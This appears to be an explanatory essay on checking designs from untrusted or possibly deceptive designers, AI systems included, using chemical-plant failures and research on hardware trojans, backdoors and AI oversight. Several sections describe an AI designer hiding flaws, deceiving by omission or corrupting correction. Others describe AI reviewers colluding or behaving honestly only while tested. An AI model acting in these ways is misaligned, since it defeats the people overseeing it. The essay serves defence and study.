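*Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (Waksman and Sethumadhavan, 2011) proposes ways to build trustworthy systems from components made by untrusted designers. One of its defences deals with a hidden function that starts only after a chip has run for a certain time. The system regularly cuts the power to each unit of the chip, which wipes the unit's memory, so that no unit ever runs longer without a reset than it did in a test it passed. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, an article that explains the defence, gives the example of a test lasting 10 million clock cycles. A finished chip running at a billion cycles a second completes that many in a hundredth of a second, so the system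 must reset each unit more than a hundred times a second.

The system must save any work in progress outside the unit before each reset. The saved data could include a record of elapsed time, but the article argues that even one honest tester would notice the extra information during the tests. Memory that survives a power cut could still hold such a record, though few units need that kind of memory.

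Another of these defences stops a designer from using a particular input as a trigger. Suppose the unit squares numbers, and the system needs the square of 7. The system multiplies 7 by a random number, say 3, and sends the unit 21. The unit returns 441, which the system divides by 3² to get 49. The unit never receives the 7, so a designer can't rely on any chosen number reaching it. This works only for calculations with a suitable mathematical structure. It can't mask a reactor's temperature, because the chemicals inside are exposed to the actual temperature.

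Resets also work less well in a plant. Operators can empty and clean a reactor between batches, but that does not reverse corrosion or metal fatigue. The owner would have to replace the affected parts before they had been in service longer than the tested ones. That may be affordable for hoses, seals and perhaps capillary tubes, but not for a whole plant.

### A secret number of tests

If testers always run a device exactly 1,000,000 times, they will miss a flaw that takes effect on the next run. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) showed how testing can give a numerical guarantee against a hostile manufacturer. In its scheme, the testers choose the number of tests at random and keep it secret, and the owner then uses the device only a limited number of times.

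Suppose the testers choose the number of tests at random from 1 to 1,000,000, with each number equally likely, and the owner then uses the device 1,000 times. The designer has to decide in advance when the flaw will take effect, for example on run 500,000. If the testers run at least 500,000 tests, they see the flaw. If they run fewer than 499,000, the owner stops using the device before the flaw takes effect. The flaw does harm only if the number of tests is between 499,000 and 499,999. The chance of that is 1,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.1%, and no other choice gives the designer a better chance.

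In general, if the testers draw a number from 1 to t and the owner then uses the device n times, the designer's chance is at most n/t. This holds only if the device can't distinguish a test from real use, as Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues (2018) explain in *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*. The scheme ensures this by splitting each input into random-looking pieces and sending them to three chips, so that no chip receives anything recognisable. Several groups of three chips work in parallel, and a small trusted circuit takes a majority vote. With three groups, the bound becomes (4n/t)², or 0.0016% in the example.

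Bronchain and colleagues built a prototype from ordinary commercial chips. They estimated that a $640 system with 13 groups could encrypt a gigabit of data after a week of testing, with a chance of error below one in 10²⁶. By their formula, the maximum number of tests would have to be about 27,000 times the number of later uses. The guarantee would end once the system had encrypted the gigabit.

A plant that has to run for decades gains much less from this approach. To keep the chance of a timed failure below 0.1% over 30 years, the owner would have to choose the length of the trial at random from a range of up to 30,000 years. Even a 50% limit would need a range of up to 60 years, with an average trial of 30 years. The trial would also wear the plant out. Voting among three reactors wouldn't help much either, because two working reactors can't prevent the damage if the third explodes.

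Secret test lengths suit equipment that runs only briefly. If an emergency pump will never have to run for more than ten hours in total, its owner could first test it for a random length of time, up to 1,000 hours. That would limit the chance of a timed failure during those ten hours of use to about 1%, provided the trial resembled a real emergency and did not wear out the pump.

Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, in *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, propose a simpler scheme that uses 12 copies of an unmodified chip. Testers try each copy on up to T inputs. During use, a trusted circuit sends the same input to some of the copies and checks that their outputs match. If the share of wrong outputs is much higher than one in T, the scheme will very probably detect the problem. But copies with the same rare flaw can agree on a wrong answer, so a small share of errors may get through.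 The proof also assumes that the chip has no changing internal state and that its inputs are independent of one another. Neither assumption holds in a chemical plant, where deposits build up and each hour's temperature depends on the last.

### Checking while the plant runs

Cryptographers who study sabotaged software distinguish testing a program before use from checking it throughout use. A tester who samples inputs before use can establish that the program is correct on nearly all inputs of that kind, but it might still be wrong on one that the tester had almost no chance of picking. A checker that examines every real input and output can catch that error when it occurs.

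Such a checker has to be trustworthy, and the trustworthy option is often less capable. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a government that trusts only chips made in its own country. India's chip factories were then 25 years behind the best, and their chips were about 100 million times worse on a measure combining size and energy use.

Their system, Zebra, has a fast untrusted chip do each calculation and a slow trusted chip check it. The trusted chip sends unpredictable queries about the intermediate steps and rejects the answer if the replies are inconsistent. This can take less computation than repeating the calculation, just as confirming that 59 × 61 = 3,599 is quicker than finding two factors of 3,599.

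For some calculations, Zebra did two to three times better than the trusted technology alone, but only when the untrusted chip was more than a decade ahead and the calculation had a suitable form. Wahby and colleagues acknowledge that checking the fast chip takes far more resources than trusting it. A trusted party must also do some work in advance, which *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) counts as further overhead.

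A simple controller, built by people with no connection to the designer, can compare a reactor's temperature, pressure and flow with the tested limits, even though the reactor can't be mathematically proved safe. The controller catches only what the sensors measure, and false alarms will sometimes stop the plant needlessly. If a plant has 100 sensors and each gives a false alarm once in ten years, this will happen about ten times a year.

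The controller also needs an effective way to respond. At T2, ten minutes passed between the operator's report of a cooling problem and the explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the operating procedures contained no instructions for a loss of cooling. An earlier version had included an instruction to open the water valve and its manual bypass fully. Nobody knows whether that would have worked, because investigators could not establish which part of the cooling system had failed.

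Wahby and colleagues suggest that a system like theirs may need a kill switch in case the untrusted chip returns wrong answers. Switching off a chip usually stops what it is doing, but T2's reaction produced its own heat, so switching off the heating would not have stopped it. In the Board's tests, the mixture warmed by more than 20 degrees a second at its fastest, and a controller would have had to act well before it reached that rate.

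### Limiting the damage

Owners can also limit how much harm a failure does, which helps whether the flaw is an honest mistake or deliberate.

One way is to keep less material in the plant. The Board estimated that the T2 explosion released as much energy as 1,400 pounds of TNT, or nearly 70 grams per litre of the reactor's full capacity. At the same rate, a 5-millilitre capillary would release as much energy as a third of a gram of TNT. If all 3,200 capillaries failed at once, the total would be about 1.1 kilograms. This rough comparison leaves out the tanks that supply the capillaries, which the owner would also have to keep small or put somewhere else.

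Protective systems can also limit the damage if their designers allow for the worst reaction the materials can produce. The first step of T2's process normally ran at 50 pounds per square inch (psi), and the reactor's rated limit was 600 psi. The safety disc was set at 400 psi, which was below that limit but too high to stop the runaway. A setting of 75 psi would probably have saved the reactor.

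The Board needed its own laboratory tests to work this out. If an AI system designs both the process and its protection, a mistake or deception about the worst case will affect both. A separate team should therefore run the tests and choose the settings. However, a disc set cautiously, to burst at 75 in a process that runs at 50, will sometimes burst unnecessarily, ruining the batch and releasing flammable vapour. T2 also used the same reactor for two later steps, so the lower setting would have had to suit those too.

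Distance is a cruder protection, but it requires only a limit on how much energy the plant could release, not knowledge of how it might fail. The T2 explosion damaged buildings up to a quarter of a mile away. A circle with that radius covers about 126 acres, and T2 had leased five. The blast also destroyed a trucking company's office trailer 250 feet from the reactor. Nobody was inside, because the company had sent its staff home early before a holiday.

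### Failures that people can correct afterwards

Keeping the possible damage small also makes it easier to learn from failures. In *Low stakes alignment*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't matter much, so that people care only about average behaviour over a long period. They can then let an AI system make mistakes, collect data on them, and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. He treats preventing catastrophes as a separate problem, because a single bad decision could cause one.

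In Christiano's formal version, the system's total loss should exceed that of a system that always acted as people intended by no more than roughly ρk√T. Here ρ is the most loss that one bad decision can cause, k is the number of decisions the system makes before people can correct it, and T is the total number of decisions. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for simple learning problems, and Christiano argues that similar limits should hold for modern AI systems.

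The same reasoning applies loosely to a plant. Suppose a bad batch costs at most $1,000 (ρ), and the owner needs ten batches to find and correct a fault (k). Over 100 batches the formula gives $100,000, or $1,000 a batch. Over 10,000 batches it gives $1 million, or $100 a batch, because the owner keeps learning. Smaller inventories reduce ρ, and closer monitoring reduces k. If one batch could kill people, ρ is so large that the result is not reassuring.

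An owner can bring a full-scale plant into use gradually, perhaps starting with small batches and short runs and increasing both in steps. Unlike a pilot, this tests the real equipment with its real staff and water supply. A flaw that depends on size or load will appear once the plant reaches the level that triggers it, even if the designer knew about every earlier test. But the owner then learns of the flaw from a failure at full scale, which is acceptable only if the stakes are low.

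Scaling up in smaller steps doesn't always make a failure milder. If a machine vibrates a little more with each increase in load, the owner can stop in time. But a self-heating pile slightly above its critical size will ignite, as a much larger one would. When a flaw has a threshold like this, the next step is safe only if the possible damage is limited.

Gradual operation also misses conditions that happen not to arise. T2 completed 133 of its enlarged batches before the cooling failed at a critical moment. The company ran its cooling equipment until it broke, and a drain valve had already failed at least once during production. A new plant's owner would do better to test such failures deliberately while the batches are still small enough to be harmless, though small batches also lose heat more easily.

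Some harms are too slow or scattered for anyone to notice and correct. Christiano warns that even if every decision is low-stakes, the world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand. Leaded petrol did harm in a similar way, since no single tankful made a noticeable difference. Christiano's definition of low stakes also requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt the correction process quickly. An AI that designs a plant should therefore not control the plant's sensors, its records or the decision to increase its load.

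The owner still has to judge which failures would be reversible and how much damage the worst one could do. For a novel design, that judgment may require someone other than the designer to understand how the design works.

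## Can reviewers find a hidden flaw by examining the design?

A pilot shows only how a design behaves at small scale, but the drawings, recipes and code also describe the full-scale plant. Reviewers who study them might notice a flaw that no small test would trigger. Their chances depend partly on how much easier it is to check a design than to invent one, and AI safety researchers disagree about that.

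### Is checking easier than inventing?

Paul Christiano, who proposed the definition of low-stakes decisions, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". The 2022 piece replies to a pessimistic essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Everyday experience often supports Christiano's view. For example, few people could design a computer chip, but anyone can run programs on one and time them.

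Timing a chip, though, tests the finished product doing its real job, and nobody can run that test on a plant that hasn't been built. Reviewers have only the documents and the pilot results. From these they must establish that no condition at full scale will make the design fail, and a deceptive designer needs them to overlook only one.

Reviewers can use a second AI system to help find flaws. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, says in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but can much more easily judge whether a bug is real once a second AI system points it out. Many physical flaws are also easier to confirm than to find. If someone had warned T2's owners about the violent decomposition, a test in a sealed calorimeter would have shown that the danger was real.

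John Wentworth thinks Christiano is badly wrong, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) he traces most of their disagreements about AI to this one. He expects that if he thoroughly researched any of the things he has bought for his house, such as a keyboard, a carpet or a refrigerator, he would find it worse than it should be in ways he had never noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice.

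Both views could be partly right, because checking a design may be easier than inventing it but still too hard. If a design takes 10,000 hours to produce and 1,000 to check, reviewers with only 100 hours will approve or reject it without examining most of it. A firm about to spend hundreds of millions on a plant can at least afford far more checking than someone buying a refrigerator.

### Questions that nobody asks

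More review time doesn't help reviewers who never think of the right question. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines asking a future AI system for a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. It works as promised, and he shares the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have said yes, but it had no reason to mention this unasked.

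This danger depends on scale. A single generator with a careful owner may do no harm, but among millions of generators, some will have dangerous owners. Asking the designer one question would have revealed the problem, which no test of a single generator could do.

Leaded petrol, Wentworth's historical example, also did its harm through widespread use. But it is weaker evidence that reviewers overlook such flaws, because public health experts, including the physician Alice Hamilton, warned about the lead in the 1920s. The people in charge did not act on the warnings, and companies sold the petrol anyway.

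Reviewers can't always locate a flaw from a failure, either. The discussion below Wentworth's 2024 essay describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If each part has a 99% chance of being right, the product works only 37% of the time, but a failure raises the probability that any particular part is bad only from 1% to 1.6%. Finding the bad part may be a large project.

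Max Harms is somewhat more hopeful about learning by trial and error. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), his response to Wentworth, he asks whether researchers could start with a fairly obedient AI system and carefully improve it until it reliably accepted human correction. He guesses they would have a 75% chance of surviving a sudden jump in the system's abilities, a 50% chance of surviving deception, and a 30% chance of surviving their own confusion about what they wanted. Multiplying these gives about 11%, so he expects the attempt to fail but doesn't think anyone can know that it would.

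Wentworth replied that when people can't observe what matters, they measure something easier and usually misunderstand how the two are related. He thinks they would do better to ignore the easier measurement. A pilot is one such measurement, so his advice, taken literally, would mean ignoring pilots. That seems too strong for ships, because naval architects have compared towing-tank predictions with real ships for more than a century. His advice is more persuasive for a first-of-a-kind design, for which nobody has made such a comparison.

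### Designs that reviewers can't understand

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute's co-founder, Yudkowsky, argues that an AI system much cleverer than people will consider options they would never think of, and that its plans will take effect through a world they only partly understand. He concludes that people can't tell from inspecting the plans whether the results will be good. As an example, he writes that someone in the thirteenth century who saw a correct design for an air conditioner still wouldn't understand why the air came out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they didn't know.

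That person could build one and feel the cold air, but couldn't predict what millions of them would do. Even the engineers who invented modern air conditioning missed one of its full-scale effects. Many units contained chlorofluorocarbons, and chemists didn't work out that these gases could damage the ozone layer until 1974, about four decades after they came into use.

Most failures during scale-up have involved much more familiar science. Federal investigators explained the T2 explosion with ordinary laboratory tests, and Frank-Kamenetskii's theory of self-heating dates from the 1930s. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with plans powerful enough to save the world, and he thinks any plan people could fully check would be too weak for that. But a firm that wants a better chemical plant can settle for a design its engineers understand.

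### Working out the full-scale behaviour independently

Reviewers can avoid relying on the designer's account by making their own predictions. They use the drawings and recipes, but not the designer's forecasts, to calculate from known physics how the design should behave at pilot size and at full scale. They write down both predictions before the pilot runs. If the pilot's results differ from their prediction, they have misunderstood something, even if the results are better than expected.

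Reviewers can sometimes calculate the most damage a flaw could do without knowing what triggers it. Suppose the ingredients in a reactor can release at most 500 kilojoules per kilogram, and warming a kilogram by one degree takes 2 kilojoules. The mixture can then heat itself by at most 250 degrees, whatever sets it off. If it normally runs at 80°C, it can't get hotter than 330°C without heat from outside. A vessel that can withstand the pressure at 330°C will survive any runaway reaction in that mixture.

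The 500 kilojoules must include the heat from every reaction the ingredients could undergo. A figure based only on the reaction T2 wanted would have left out the decomposition that destroyed its reactor. Chemists can guard against this by assuming the ingredients turn into whichever products would release the most heat. This limit is cautious and may lead to a more expensive vessel than the process needs.

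Better theory seems to have made full-scale structures safer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper understanding of civil engineering later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections must also have contributed.

Reviewers should also refuse any part whose purpose they can't explain for themselves. Under this rule, they would have rejected Thompson's evolved circuit, which depended on cells with no visible connection to its output. They will also reject some good designs, and can then ask the designer for a simpler version. If the simpler version costs 10% more, the firm can decide whether understanding the design is worth the extra money.

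The rule doesn't help when the reviewers' own theory is missing something, because everything in the design might still look well explained. The calculation for the sorghum silo, for example, left out the biological processes that can also heat stored crops.

### Guide words

The hazard and operability study, which a consultant recommended to T2, is a method for generating questions that reviewers might not think of. Engineers at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries developed it in the 1960s. A team divides the plant into small sections and lists what each is supposed to do. The team then applies a standard set of guide words, usually "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than", to quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure.

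For T2's reactor, one line of the study might have looked like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Section and quantity | Cooling water to the reactor, flow |
| Guide word | No |
| Possible causes | The control valve sticks shut, or the city supply fails |
| Consequence | The mixture keeps heating, to an unknown temperature |
| Existing protection | A manual bypass, and a safety disc set at 400 psi |
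| Action | Test what the mixture does without cooling, then reconsider the disc and add a second water supply |

The team can write this line without knowing about the second reaction. The word "unknown" is enough to justify a test, and the test would have revealed the reaction.

A plant with 40 sections and five quantities in each would have 40 × 5 × 7 = 1,400 lines. The team can skip the lines that make no sense, such as "reverse temperature". At five minutes a line, the rest would take at most about 117 hours, or three working weeks.

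Reviewers can apply the same words to the differences between the pilot and the full-scale plant. If Synthron's managers had applied "more" to batch size, they would have asked whether the condenser could handle a batch 12% larger. Applying "other than" to how people use a product might have led Wentworth to the question about the bomb, but only if the team had thought to list use as something that could vary.

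These questions also make it harder for a designer to deceive by omission. The BBA never asked Arconic for separate fire results on cassettes, so Arconic could leave them out. A line-by-line study would have forced the company to disclose the failed test or lie explicitly. An AI designer might well answer honestly, since the models Järviniemi and colleagues studied often admitted, when asked directly, that an attack would cause real harm.

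But the designer should not fill in the consequences or decide which protections are adequate. The team needs enough knowledge to judge the answers, which may be difficult with a novel design. The guide words are also public, so a deceptive designer could look for a flaw that takes effect only when two things change at once. The 1,400 lines form 979,300 pairs, and at five minutes per pair, one team would need about 40 years to study them all. Teams therefore have to choose which combinations to study, and may leave out the one that would reveal the flaw.

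### What a proof covers

Expert reviewers can miss an error even in a short argument. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found a mistake. A proof-checking program might have caught the mistake, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, however persuasive the author is.

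A proof can also cover more cases than anyone could test. Suppose that, in a mathematical model of a reactor, the mixture at 150°C produces at most 40 kilowatts of heat and the cooling removes at least 60. The temperature must then fall whenever it is at 150°C. A batch that starts cooler can never get hotter than that, because it would have to be warming as it passed 150°C. This holds for every batch in the model that starts below 150°C, including any that a deceptive designer hoped nobody would try.

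But if a reaction missing from the model makes the real mixture produce 70 kilowatts at 150°C, the reactor will overheat. The proof will still be valid, since it only established what happens if the stated limits are correct. The temperature limit may also be the wrong requirement, because a reactor that stays below 150°C could still leak a poisonous gas.

Dalrymple and colleagues want to build AI safety on proofs like this. Their "guaranteed safe AI" has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit. The world model must include every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overestimate danger rather than underestimate it. In the reactor example, if measurements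 showed that the mixture produced between 30 and 36 kilowatts, the model might use 40.

They argue that tests alone can't provide such assurance, partly because conditions can change afterwards. For example, human drivers may get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them. A trial with a few cars probably wouldn't reveal this.

A proof would miss it too if the world model assumed that drivers would not change. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes this objection more generally. The speaker says that the approach hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that engineers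 have known about such limits for decades. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to prove how a real system will behave.

A proof of safety still depends on an accurate model of the plant, even if, as some advocates argue, clever adversaries call for a higher standard than ordinary engineering and only a proof can cover every attack open to them. But a proof can still be useful because it replaces the hard question of whether the plant is safe with narrower questions about whether the model is accurate. An independent laboratory can test, for example, whether a mixture produces more than 40 kilowatts at 150°C. This benefit is lost if the AI system that designed the plant also writes the model, since it could leave the flaw out.

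Recent work has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, supports these ideas. According to its *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA revised its programme in May 2026 to focus on mathematical tools and cybersecurity, in response to rapid progress in AI. It cancelled one of the programme's original technical areas as part of the change, according to *Funded projects*. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* describes a toolkit that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified products much faster.

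Faster proofs should help most with software, such as a plant's control software or the code for training an AI model, because a program is already close to a mathematical object. The plant itself contains worn valves and impure ingredients, and proofs won't establish how quickly its pipes corrode.

### Using other AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could also work through guide words and calculations much faster than human teams. But several reviewers are much better than one only if they tend to miss different flaws.

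Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual rule for redundant parts, which they also apply to groups of AI models that look for malicious inputs. If each of two parts fails at most once in n times, and the failures are independent, both fail at most once in n² times. The table applies the same reasoning to AI reviewers that each miss 30% of flaws. In the last column, half of the flaws that any one reviewer misses are flaws that none of them can find.

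| Reviewers | Flaws that all miss, if independent | Flaws that all miss, with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 15.0% |

If reviewers share blind spots, going from one reviewer to three halves the risk of missing a flaw, but adding seven more barely reduces it further. A deceptive designer could do more damage by choosing a flaw from the 15% that every reviewer misses.

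Leading AI models are likely to share blind spots because they learn from much of the same public text. If a textbook gives the wrong value for some property, models from competing companies may all repeat it. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in 27 separately written programs, which failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Copies of the designer are even worse reviewers because they were also trained the same way.

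A firm that wants independent reviewers should therefore choose models from different developers and give them different methods. One might simulate the plant, another work through the guide words, and human engineers do the energy calculation. Reviewers should not see the designer's arguments or each other's conclusions until they have written down their own. The designer should have no access to the reviewers, or it could submit draft after draft until one passed.

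Even reviewers with different knowledge could decide to cooperate with the designer. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* gives the example of one superintelligent system designing a machine and another, with different goals, checking it. The designer could commit to sharing the benefits with any checker that let the design through. Yudkowsky thinks this would require each system to reason reliably about the other's code, which systems of roughly human ability could not do. Simpler kinds of collusion might not require such reasoning. A reviewer whose training rewarded finished projects could approve a doubtful design without any agreement.

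Firms can discourage collusion by rewarding reviewers for each flaw that an experiment confirms, and by measuring how many flaws they find. Suppose engineers put known flaws into 30 designs and a reviewer finds every one. By the rule of three, the reviewer probably misses fewer than 10% of flaws like those. It may do worse on flaws that the engineers couldn't have invented, and a colluding reviewer might recognise the test and report flaws honestly only until it ends. In tests on sabotaged AI research, reviewers have had modest success even without collusion.

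Reviewers will sometimes disagree, and then people have to decide which to believe. In Wentworth's story of the medieval lord, one AI system warns that the powder will explode, while another says that the ceremony for making it lets people see distant places. The lord can listen to them argue and still not know which is right. A modern engineer can often settle such a dispute with a small experiment. But if the reviewers disagree about something that happens only at full scale, a small test can't settle it, and the owner should treat the warning as a reason to limit the possible damage.

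### Flaws that no reviewer can find

Machine-learning models can contain hidden behaviour that no practical inspection can find. A model may contain a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes its output when a trigger appears in the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model.

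They proved that a dishonest company could give the bank a model with a backdoor that the bank had no practical way to detect. A reviewer who could only run the model could not find any input on which it differed from an honestly trained one. For certain training methods, even a full description of the model and its training data would not reveal the backdoor. The proofs, like much of modern encryption, assume that some mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no detector could find, however much computing power it had.

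A defender may still be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. One of its examples is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels, so the answer should be x + y.

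Each attempt uses the program three times, so the chance that all three outputs are right is 0.85³, or 61%. If the user makes 101 attempts with different values of u and takes the most common answer, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 1%. The user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

Like the masking of a chip's inputs, this works only for calculations with a suitable structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for other models, including those whose correct answers lie close to a linear or polynomial function. Their methods require no assumption about the model's honesty that the user can't check, but the user must know what kind of function the correct answers follow. A reactor close to thermal runaway has no such pattern, and each extra question would require running another batch.

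Other researchers try to contain hidden behaviour instead of removing it. *ServeGuard* (2026), for example, assumes that some backdoors are undetectable and aims to confine their effects. Keeping a plant within its tested range follows the same strategy.

### When defence is possible

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who sees each input as it arrives and has to say whether it is the trigger, but doesn't have to find the backdoor in advance. In the paper's game, an attacker first chooses an honest function that answers yes or no. A trigger is then chosen at random, and the attacker alters the function so that its answer changes on the trigger but on no more than a small share, ε, of inputs overall.

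With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε × d, where ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker can change and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how varied the possible functions are. This dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the functions can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If d is 1,000 and the attacker can change one input in a million, ε × d is 0.001, and the defender will nearly always be right. If the attacker can change one input in a thousand, ε × d is 1, and the defender may do no better than guessing.

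Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever a computer can efficiently learn the functions from examples. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for computer programs in general, because an attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out what it does.

Defence is especially quick for a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of following any particular path of 20 questions. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever an input follows an unusually long path, without knowing the trigger. Similarly, a plant's control software might be able to stop the plant before following any branch that no test had covered.

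All of these defences work only if the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender could not tell the honest function from the altered one. The designer of a plant can choose the trigger, such as vessel size. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their analogy with AI systems that behave well only during training, since those triggers aren't random either.

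### How much of this applies to a plant?

The impossibility results are about models and programs, which can compute almost anything. A tank of chemicals is more constrained because it must conserve energy, and a reviewer can calculate the most heat it could release without knowing what the designer intended. So there is no reason to think that flaws in physical designs are undetectable in the same strict sense, though reviewers may still miss them.

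The results do apply to the software in a modern plant. If an AI system supplies a complicated control program with the plant, reviewers may be unable to rule out a backdoor, however long they look. They can instead insist on a simple controller from someone else. A firm that asks an AI system to design another AI model doesn't have that option, because the model is the product.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that defenders of AI models might do better if they could see the whole training process as well as the finished model. Reviewers of a plant could similarly ask for a record of every version the designer considered and every simulation it ran. If the designer simulated the plant at full size, rejected the result and then submitted only the pilot's figures, reviewers could see from the record where to look. The firm would have to collect this record automatically as the work proceeded,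 because a deceptive designer could leave things out of any record it wrote itself.
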